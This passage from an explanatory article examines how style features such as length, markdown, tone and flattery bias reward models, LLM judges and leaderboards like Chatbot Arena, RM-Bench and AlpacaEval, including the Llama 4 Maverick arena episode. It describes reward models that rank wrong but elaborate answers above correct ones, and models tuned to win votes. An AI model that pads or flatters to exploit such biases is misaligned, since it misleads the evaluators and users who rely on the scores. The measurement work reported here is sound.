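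D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose addressing missing overlap by prompting a model for shorter or longer answers. This is easy and probably worth doing, but such a prompt may change more than the length. A model told to be brief might leave out padding, an example or a step that would have exposed a mistake. An answer can therefore be shortened in many ways, and voters may like some of the results much better than others. Counterfactual rewrites, which change one attribute of a finished answer and try to keep the rest, come closer to what the editor in the examples does.

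### Matching the question to the purpose

A company that wants to predict which model its users will choose needs the total effect, and so the raw ranking, if its users resemble the site's voters and will see the models' default style. Adjusting for length would make the forecast worse. In the example where length was only a habit, the company would expect 55% of users to prefer A when 67% would. Epidemiologists often make the same choice. *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* notes that studies comparing immigrants' health with other people's usually aim to estimate total effects, and that researchers should then not adjust for risk factors on the causal path from country of birth to illness.

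If the company plans to limit answers to 150 words, it needs the direct effect at 150 words. A leaderboard adjusted to equal length may not give it, because two models that tie at 600 words can differ a lot at 150. The most reliable approach is to give both models the word limit and collect new votes.

The direct effect is the better guide to capability when models differ in length out of habit, and the raw ranking is better when they differ because one gives more useful content. Most people looking at a leaderboard don't know which is the case, so a large gap between a model's raw and adjusted ranks is a reason to check its answers, not evidence of cheating. Where questions have checkable answers, grading them is better than relying on either ranking. In the example with the correct answers, A's accuracy is 80% and B's is 50%, but neither the 65% nor the 50% win rate shows this.

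A reward model scores answers without information about which model wrote them, so training one requires estimating the effect of a feature rather than the effect of a model. The developer needs to know how much better an answer becomes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. For the student who asked for 17% of 240, that means estimating the value of the worked steps separately from the value of the remark about useful percentages, even if both are twenty words long.

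## Measuring how far style moves a score

A reward model is easier to study than human voters, because anyone who has a copy can score as many altered answers as they like. The easiest check is to count a feature in existing answers and see whether the scores rise with it. A stricter check is to compare the scores of answers that have the same content in different formats. To test features that can't simply be removed, such as tone, researchers have to rewrite the answer.

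### Counting features

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) counts the characters, paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks in each answer, and measures the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the question. It then splits RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better, by whether the better answer has more or less of a given feature. FsfairX, an older reward model, chose the better answer 95.1% of the time when it was the longer one and 77.9% of the time when it was the shorter one. For GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters, the figures were 89.9% and 89.3%, so it appears unaffected by length.

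That impression is probably wrong. On RM-Bench, which controls for style, GRM was right 86.7% of the time when the better answer had the more elaborate style, but only 45.7% of the time when the worse answer did. RM-Bench varies markdown as well as length, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the RewardBench test. But RewardBench pairs also differ in many other ways, and the short better answers may have been easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to length.

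Counts also depend on which pairs a dataset contains. Every reward model that Shinoda and colleagues tested scored either 66.67% or 100% on the pairs whose better answer had less bold text, as one would expect if there were only three such pairs. Counts are therefore useful for choosing which features to test, but they can't show whether a reward model responds to a feature.

### Matching pairs on content

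Markdown is the easiest feature to isolate because a researcher can delete it and leave the words alone. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, had a language model write 500 formatted answers and then remove the markup without paraphrasing. A program checked that one version of each answer contained valid markdown and that the other contained none, and the researchers read 50 pairs to confirm that the information was the same. For each pair they define a format gap:

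gap = r(markdown version) − r(plain version)

where r is the reward. A consistent gap must come from the markup, since nothing else differs.

The gap means little on its own because every reward model has its own scale, so it needs to be compared with how much the model rewards correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scores three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, gets 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the reward only to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raises the reward to 4.66. The added words changed the reward by 0.19, compared with 0.01 for the error.

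### How RM-Bench works

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark around that comparison, with 1,327 prompts that each have a right answer and a wrong one. For the 129 chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with factual errors, using a prompt designed to get around its training. Human annotators checked both. For the 529 maths and 228 coding prompts, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The other 441 prompts test safety. Some make harmful requests, which the right answer refuses. Others make harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the right answer helps.

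The researchers then produced three versions of every answer. GPT-4o's normal output is detailed and uses markdown. They prompted the model to remove the formatting, which gave a detailed plain version, and to summarise that, which gave a concise one. Three right answers and three wrong ones make nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
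| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed with markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the reward model's average accuracy over the three comparisons where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers the comparisons where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and Hard accuracy covers those where the wrong answer does.

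A reward model that ignored style and could not tell right answers from wrong ones would score about 50% in all nine cells. Failing to spot errors therefore can't explain a Hard score well below 50%. A model with such a score must be favouring the wrong answers for some reason, and the obvious one is their more elaborate style.

A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose being right adds a to the log-odds that an answer gets the higher reward, and having the more elaborate style adds b. Then

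Normal = σ(a), Easy = σ(a + b), Hard = σ(a − b)

where σ is the logistic function. Hard accuracy falls below 50% exactly when b is larger than a. The log-odds of the Normal score give an estimate of a, and half the difference between the log-odds of the Easy and Hard scores gives an estimate of b. These are rough figures, because each score averages over very different prompts. The table applies them to scores from Liu and colleagues, from Shinoda and colleagues (for INF-ORM), and from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a newer family of reward models.

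| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | a (being right) | b (style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 0.83 | 1.46 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
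| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 2.94 | 0.81 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 3.44 | 0.52 |

The 2024 Skywork model had the highest average in the original test, 70.1%, but scored 46.6% on the Hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from chance. On Hard maths problems it was right only 28.4% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the 46.6% as an average, but it is this model's Hard score.

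Its successors do far better, mostly because they are better at recognising right answers. Between the 2024 model and the 2025 Llama model of the same size, a nearly tripled while b fell by about a quarter. A model can therefore score 86.5% on Hard and still substantially prefer elaborate answers, and that preference could determine which answer it scores higher when two are about equally correct.

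A high Hard score can also come from a bias toward plainer answers. SOLAR seems to have had this bias, since it did better on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones. A length correction that Shinoda and colleagues tested on FsfairX raised Hard accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% but cut Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%. A reward model unaffected by style would score about the same on all three measures, so one measure alone is not enough to identify such a model.

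Many recent papers nevertheless give only the average. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% for its own system and 92.8% for the Skywork-V2 Llama model, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) also averages over the difficulty levels. An average of 70% could mean 70% on every level or 95%, 75% and 40%. The old problem also persists in newly trained models. The baseline in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Skywork's earlier preference data, scores 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard. Small differences between papers deserve little weight, though, because the scores reported for a single model can vary. InternLM2-20B scores 50.7% on Hard in the original results and 62.8% in the table that *Patterning in Practice* reproduces.

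The answers in RM-Bench are also less closely matched than the grid suggests. In the chat prompts, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351, so even some Normal comparisons favour the wrong answer on length. Removing markdown from the right safety answers cut them from 385 tokens to 172, far more than the markup alone could account for. The concise answers are summaries that leave things out, so some Hard comparisons set a short correct answer against a fuller one with a mistake in it. Most people would still want the correct answer to win, but a loss doesn't prove that headings and bold type caused it.

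It is less clear how well RM-Bench predicts the results of training. Across four reward models, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and how well language models trained with those reward models did on maths, coding and safety tasks. The correlation for RewardBench was 0.21, and neither was statistically significant. In tests by Shinoda and colleagues, the reward model INF-ORM had the best average score on both benchmarks, but language models trained on its labels often did worse than those trained on labels from much smaller reward models with a bias correction.

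### Rewriting an answer to change one attribute

A program can delete asterisks but not a positive tone, so a researcher can instead ask a language model to rewrite an answer with a negative tone, changing nothing else, and then compare the rewards. But the language model does change other things. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites, whatever the instructions. If the reward model penalizes typos, the corrections will raise the reward, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the increase to the change in tone.

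Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They have the language model change the attribute and then change it back, and they compare the two rewrites instead of comparing either with the original. Both rewrites have been through the same process, so both should have corrected spelling. Let y be the original answer, y′ the first rewrite and y″ the second. The estimated effect of having the attribute is

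- r(y″) − r(y′) if the original had the attribute
- r(y′) − r(y″) if it did not

and the average over many answers estimates the attribute's causal effect on the reward.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect, namely whether a film review begins with a vowel. They then added typos, but only to reviews that did begin with one. FsfairX gave these rewards to two of the reviews and their rewrites:

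| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Begins with a consonant, has no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, which would mean an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the top review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the other, an average of −1.0. Comparing the two rewrites of each review gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, an average of −0.05, which is close to the true value of zero. On the full set of reviews, the double-rewrite estimate also stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two estimates moved further from zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

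Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the effects of everything else. Spelling corrections probably meet the first condition, but changes in length may not. Suppose a language model lengthens a short answer by adding a useful example, then removes the example when told to shorten the answer again. Only the long version has the example, so the comparison attributes the example's value to length. A third or fourth rewrite wouldn't help, because the same thing would happen each time. Reber and colleagues accept that judging a rewrite's quality is ultimately subjective, and they recommend reading the rewrites.

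They then tested several top reward models on RewardBench. The double-rewrite method gave much smaller effects for length than comparing average rewards did, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. OffsetBias, a reward model built to correct biases in FsfairX, including length bias, had improved less than it seemed to and may have started penalising complexity.

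This does not necessarily contradict the RM-Bench results, in which FsfairX itself scored 86.5% on Easy and 43.3% on Hard, because RM-Bench changes markdown, detail and length together, whereas RATE tries to change length alone. A small effect can also change which answer ranks first when the scores are close. In the Schrödinger's cat example, any length bonus above 0.01 would put the wrong answer first.

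### Comparing reward models with people

All these methods measure how far a feature moves a score. To tell whether it moves the score too far, researchers also need to know how people judge the same change.

In an early study, *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English, and edited the answers by hand where necessary. One major error was advice to treat stress with ten cups of coffee a day. Pairing every type of answer with every other, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. Crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged them, and 20 people with postgraduate degrees judged a sample of 200. The table shows Elo ratings for five of the types.

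| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

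Crowd raters scored long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which corresponds to winning 58% of comparisons between the two. Experts and GPT-4 both scored the short correct answers well above the long ones with major errors. But GPT-4 preferred long answers with several minor errors to short correct ones, and it scored answers with bad grammar below answers with major factual errors.

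This is partly a matter of substance, because an answer half as long usually says less, and the prompt for the two language models listed level of detail among the criteria. To address this, Wu and Aji asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 gave the short correct answers 1158 points, those with minor errors 993 and those with major errors 794. The crowd still rated short correct answers (963) almost the same as short answers full of major errors (955). Both language models are long obsolete, so their ratings are mainly of historical interest, but the crowd's failure to check facts may be less dated.

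*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) combined RATE's double rewriting with human votes. It tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to have less. Three people, four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each chose between the two rewrites.

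The researchers report two figures for each feature. The skew rate is how often a model prefers the version with more of that feature, and the miscalibration rate is how often the model's choice differs from that of the majority of human voters. Both are needed because a model and a group of people could each prefer the jargon-filled version half the time and still disagree on every question.

The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models' strongest preference was for structure, which was also where they came closest to human preferences. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 13% of the pairs. The LLM judges differed most strikingly from people on flattery, which they preferred in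 roughly 75–85% of cases and people in about half. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

Some of that conflict comes from the human voters. The agreement rate reported for length implies that the three voters were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs, roughly what random voting would produce, and no model can reliably match a random majority. Agreement was highest on vagueness, where the voters were three of the paper's own authors. The appendix gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a typing error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structure result is unreliable.

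The rewrites also changed more than the feature they were meant to change. In the paper's illustration of length, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one specifies aerobic exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and replaces plain words with technical ones. A reader may dislike the long answer for its jargon or like it for the 30-minute advice, rather than react to its length. Vagueness is arguably not a feature of style, since a vague answer leaves out specifics that the reader asked for.

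All four reward models were trained on the same Skywork collection as the Gemma baseline in *Patterning in Practice*, so the results may not hold for models trained on newer data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests later reward models, including the Skywork-V2 Llama model, mainly on questions with known answers, so it can compare each bias with the model's accuracy. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) uses matched pairs to test LLMs that judge scientific ideas.

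## Fitting a style-controlled leaderboard

Researchers can't go back and question the people who voted on a leaderboard, so they have to estimate the effect of style from the existing votes. In August 2024, Li and colleagues developed a way to do this for Chatbot Arena, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, and several later leaderboards have copied it.

### From a battle to a row of numbers

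Each vote, or battle, is one row in the regression data. The row has a column for every model on the site, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for the rest. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. Style control adds four columns, which compare how many tokens, headings, bold phrases and list items the two answers contain.

Simple subtraction would be a poor way to compare them. Twenty extra tokens make little difference to an answer of 500 tokens but double one of 20. LMSYS therefore divides the difference by the sum:

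relative difference = (A − B) / (A + B)

This gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The last step standardises each feature by subtracting its average over all battles and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts all four features on the same scale.

In the question about February 1900, model A's correct one-line answer is on the left and model B's wrong but well-formatted one is on the right. Suppose each feature's average is zero, and the standard deviation is 0.3 for length and 0.5 for the others. The last column multiplies each standardised difference by the coefficient LMSYS published for that feature.

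| Feature | A | B | Relative difference | Standardised | Times coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 80 | −0.6 | −2 | −0.498 |
| Headings | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.048 |
| Bold phrases | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.038 |
| List items | 0 | 3 | −1 | −2 | −0.062 |

The last column sums to −0.65, so if the two models are equally strong, the regression predicts that the correct answer wins only 34% of the time.

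The table also shows that when A has no headings, the relative difference is −1 whether B has one heading or ten, so the regression can't distinguish a sensible amount of formatting from far too much. When neither answer has any headings, the formula divides zero by zero, so the analyst has to set the difference to zero.

### The two regressions

The raw ranking comes from the ordinary Bradley–Terry regression:

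β̂ = argmin over β of (1/n) Σ loss(σ(Xᵢ · β), Yᵢ)

Here n is the number of battles, Xᵢ is the row of model columns for battle i, and β is the list of model strengths. Multiplying Xᵢ by β gives the left-hand model's strength minus the right-hand model's. The logistic function σ turns this difference into the left-hand model's predicted chance of winning, and Yᵢ is the actual outcome. The loss (binary cross-entropy) is −log of the probability the regression gave the actual outcome, so it is large when a confident prediction is wrong. "Argmin" means β̂ is the list of strengths with the smallest average loss.

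The adjusted ranking comes from the same regression with one more term:

β̂, γ̂ = argmin over β and γ of (1/n) Σ loss(σ(Xᵢ · β + Zᵢ · γ), Yᵢ)

Zᵢ contains the four standardised style differences, and γ contains their coefficients. The site fits β and γ together but shows only β̂ on the leaderboard. It also weights battles differently because some models appear more often than others.

The regression can separate the two terms because a model's answers vary in length. Suppose A and B meet 2,000 times. In half of these battles A's answer is one standard deviation longer, and A wins 58% of them. In the other half the lengths are equal, and A wins 52%. The log-odds of winning are 0.32 and 0.08, so the length coefficient is 0.24 and the difference in strength is 0.08, which is a 14-point lead for A on the Elo scale. The raw regression uses only A's overall win rate of 55%, which gives a lead of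 35 points.

The difference of 21 points is roughly 174 × 0.24 × 0.5, where 0.5 is A's average extra length in standard deviations. The same calculation gives a good estimate of how far style control will move any model. A model moves far only if voters care about a feature and the model uses much more or less of it than its opponents.

### What the coefficients mean

The published coefficient for length is 0.249. If two models are equally strong and one's answer is one standard deviation longer, that model's odds of winning are e^0.249, or about 1.28 to 1. This is a win rate of 56%, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. If the standard deviation is 0.3, as in the example, the longer answer has 86% more tokens than the shorter one.

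The coefficients for list items, headings and bold phrases are 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. Together they are worth 13 points, which is why LMSYS calls length the dominant factor and the markdown effects second-order. Two more regressions support this. Leaving out length raises the list coefficient from 0.031 to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Leaving out markdown raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267.

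Li and colleagues stress that the analysis is observational, so it doesn't show that a developer could gain 43 points by padding every answer. Some of the longer answers voters saw were longer because they were better.

### Which models moved in 2024

LMSYS wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many of their users expected. Controlling for style lowered GPT-4o-mini's rank and raised the ranks of the Claude models. The table gives the ranks of some of the models, all long since superseded.

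| Model | Raw | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts, raw → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

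The two "mini" models fell furthest, and Claude 3 Opus rose the most. A version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT stayed first in every column. LMSYS says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in LMSYS's own table it stays sixth overall and gains one place on hard prompts.

Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length adjustment and eight from the markdown adjustment, although length has by far the largest coefficient. The change in a model's rank depends on its own style as well as the coefficient, and the markdown terms capture part of the length effect when the regression omits length. So the small markdown coefficients don't show that formatting was unimportant for every model.

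### Adding tone and emojis

By 2025 the models on the site had become noticeably more cheerful. That April, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emoji counts to the regression. They had a Gemini model read each conversation and assign the chatbot's answers one of five tones, from very negative to very positive, ignoring the user's messages and the mood of the subject.

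| Feature | All features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headings | 0.0290 | – |
| List items | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold phrases | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Chen and colleagues suspected that tone and emojis might matter as much as layout. In these figures, tone matters about as much as markdown, and both matter far less than length. Emojis make almost no difference once the regression accounts for tone. Every answer has exactly one tone, so only the differences between the five tone coefficients can be interpreted.

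The raw win rates suggest a much larger effect of tone than the coefficients do. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these counts don't control for which model wrote the answer or how long it was. If each tone applies to between 10% and 50% of answers, the coefficients imply that a very positive answer should beat a neutral one only about 52% or 53% of the time when both have the same length and formatting and come from equally strong models. Most of the advantage in the counts probably arises because models that write more positively are also stronger or wordier.

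Very negative answers had surprisingly high win rates, 54% against neutral answers and 65% against negative ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult and a polite answer fails. A single coefficient for tone makes the same adjustment for an insult whether or not the user asked for it.

With all these features in the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Chen and colleagues repeat the warning that the analysis is observational and that friendlier answers may also be better.

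### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417. It got that score with an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download. In a statement on 8 April, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, promised to test the public version, and changed its rules for developers.

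In the battles, the experimental version of Llama 4 gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It placed second in the raw ranking and fifth in the style-controlled ranking, where it scored 1307. The raw and style-controlled scores come from separate regressions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much style contributed. The public version placed 32nd when LMArena tested it.

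If the two versions had differed only in length and markdown, style control should have ranked them close together. Instead, it removed three of the thirty places between them. The four features may have missed much of what Meta changed, such as tone, humour or eagerness to please. The customised model may also have given better answers to the kinds of questions people ask on the site. The Decoder also notes that many models in that part of the table had nearly the same score, so a modest difference in strength could produce a large gap in rank. In any of these cases, a model tuned to win votes can do well on a style-controlled leaderboard.

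### Style control on Arena today

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that LMArena, now called Arena, has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025. They reproduced Arena's method for their own study using the four original features, without tone or emojis.

Arena doesn't apply style control to every leaderboard. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 it went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking for models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there and it wanted to study those effects first. Search-based answers contain citations and quoted material, so a style coefficient estimated from ordinary chat may not suit them.

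In May 2026 Arena used the same technique on two problems unrelated to style. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into battles halfway through, and found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. These corrections are easier to defend than one for headings, since an answer's position on the screen has no bearing on its quality.

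Style differences could still easily rearrange the top of the table. On 22 November 2026, Arena's (2026) default text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, and only 26 points separated first place from tenth. At the 2024 coefficient, 0.6 standard deviations of extra length adds that many points. Gemini 4 Carbon led the next model by 7 points, equivalent to less than a fifth of a standard deviation of extra length.

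The coefficient may well have changed since 2024, because both the models and the voters have. Arena has released the history of its leaderboards as a public dataset, with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, so readers can check how far a particular model moves between the two rankings. Ranks, or gaps between pairs of models, are safer to compare than scores, for the same reason as with Maverick.

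### SEAL Showdown and the effect of waiting

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application. The application occasionally interrupts a conversation to offer two answers, one from the model the user was already talking to and one from another model. Scale AI added a term to its regression for whether a model was already part of the conversation.

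Its style terms differ from Arena's. They are the differences between the two answers in token count, total number of markdown elements, and loading time. The token term is a plain difference, so 100 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

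Style control moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth, and GPT-5 Chat into first. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often sent answers without markdown, which the application showed as plain text. Adjusting for markdown alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, but with all three adjustments it was ninth again. The markdown adjustment is well justified if the formatting was missing only because of how Scale connected to the models, and less so if ordinary users of those models would see the same plain text.

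Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they read the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something unmeasured could explain the result. An obvious candidate is the long reasoning some models do before they answer, which takes time and can improve the answer. In Scale's own data, the "thinking" versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on harder questions. Adjusting for loading time alone dropped the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If the extra time produced better answers, that adjustment removed credit for substance.

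### RSI Arena and the uncertainty in the coefficients

The most recent estimates come from an experiment in which AI agents trained other models. Huang and colleagues gave ten agents the same base model and six days to turn it into an assistant. People then compared the assistants in blind battles at a conference and online. Each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it before a second round. Both rounds included a reference model, NVIDIA Instruct, which NVIDIA had trained from the same base.

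They estimated the style coefficients from 795 votes in the first stage and 1,096 in the second. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, stage 1 | RSI Arena, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
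| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

In the first stage, lists and bold phrases seemed to matter more than length. In the second, length seemed to matter most and bold phrases had no effect. People's preferences probably didn't change within a few days. Long answers tend to have more lists and bold type, and with about a thousand votes a regression can't reliably separate the effects of features that occur together. The four coefficients add up to 0.68 in the first stage and 0.73 in the second, so the combined effect of style barely changed.

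That total is more than twice the 0.32 from 2024, but the comparison is unreliable. A standard deviation depends on how much an arena's answers vary, and these varied widely. In the first stage, the median answer was 61 tokens for the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 519 for the one trained by GPT-6 Astra. The intervals for length in both stages also include the 2024 value. Neither interval for list items includes the 2024 value, so these voters, or these models' lists, probably did differ from those of 2024.

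The adjustment changed the ratings substantially. In the first stage, it lowered NVIDIA Instruct by 88 points and the Astra-trained model by 66, and raised the DeepSeek-trained model by 91. The gap between the best and worst of the ten trained models shrank from 365 points to 208. NVIDIA Instruct led the Astra-trained model by 21 points in the raw ranking but was level with it after the adjustment.

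NVIDIA Instruct and the Astra-trained model tied again in the second stage after adjusting for style, although NVIDIA Instruct led by 93 points in the raw ranking. Huang and colleagues also ran a short extra round between the leading models, in which NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of 65 battles against the Astra-trained model and lost 18. The adjusted tie is only a prediction of how the two models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

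Models with longer answers tended to rank higher even after style control, which lowered the rank correlation between a model's median length and its rating from 0.78 to 0.72. The DeepSeek-trained model gained the most between the stages, narrowing its adjusted gap to NVIDIA Instruct from 207 points to 35 while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its longer answers may have contained much that the short ones left out, or the regression may have corrected too little for such a large change in length. Other models did well without writing more. The Astra-trained model kept its place while cutting its median answer from 519 tokens to 305, and the one trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers about as long as before.

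## Correcting an automatic judge for length and style

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an LLM judge to compare answers instead. This makes correction easier in some ways, because every model can answer the same questions against the same opponent, and an analyst can rerun a comparison with the answers in the opposite order, the formatting removed, or new instructions for the judge. But a single judge's bias affects every comparison, whereas the differing tastes of many voters partly cancel out. Developers can also query the judge as often as they like while tuning a model to raise its score.

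There is also less reason to keep the effect of presentation in an automatic judge's scores. A human voter may prefer a table because it helps them choose, for example, a phone contract, but an automatic judge doesn't use the answer for anything. Its preference for tables is worth keeping only if human readers share it.

### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The benchmark originally did not correct for length because people had shown similar biases in the developers' data. But Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit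 the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

Their correction is a logistic regression with three terms:

log-odds of a win = θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ

The first term, θ, is the model's strength relative to the baseline. In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. In the last term, γ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the model's chances.

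The function tanh rises steeply near zero and then levels off at 1. If φ is 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gains 0.76 in log-odds. Going from two standard deviations to four adds only 0.04. This fits the reasonable assumption that once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, a judge gives little extra credit for more words.

The difficulty term accounts for the fact that the baseline might be far better at some tasks, such as coding, than at others. Including it makes the other estimates more precise. Dubois and colleagues estimate γ once, from all the models together, and then fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores.

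The corrected win rate is the average of the win probabilities across instructions, with the length term set to zero for each one. Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 1, the difficulty term is zero, and the model's answer is two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, which makes the length term 0.96. The log-odds are −0.4 + 0.96 = 0.56, a 64% chance of winning. Without the length term they are −0.4, a 40% chance. After the correction, a model still scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping model and baseline turns a win rate of 40% into one of 60%. Dividing the win rate by length would lose both properties.

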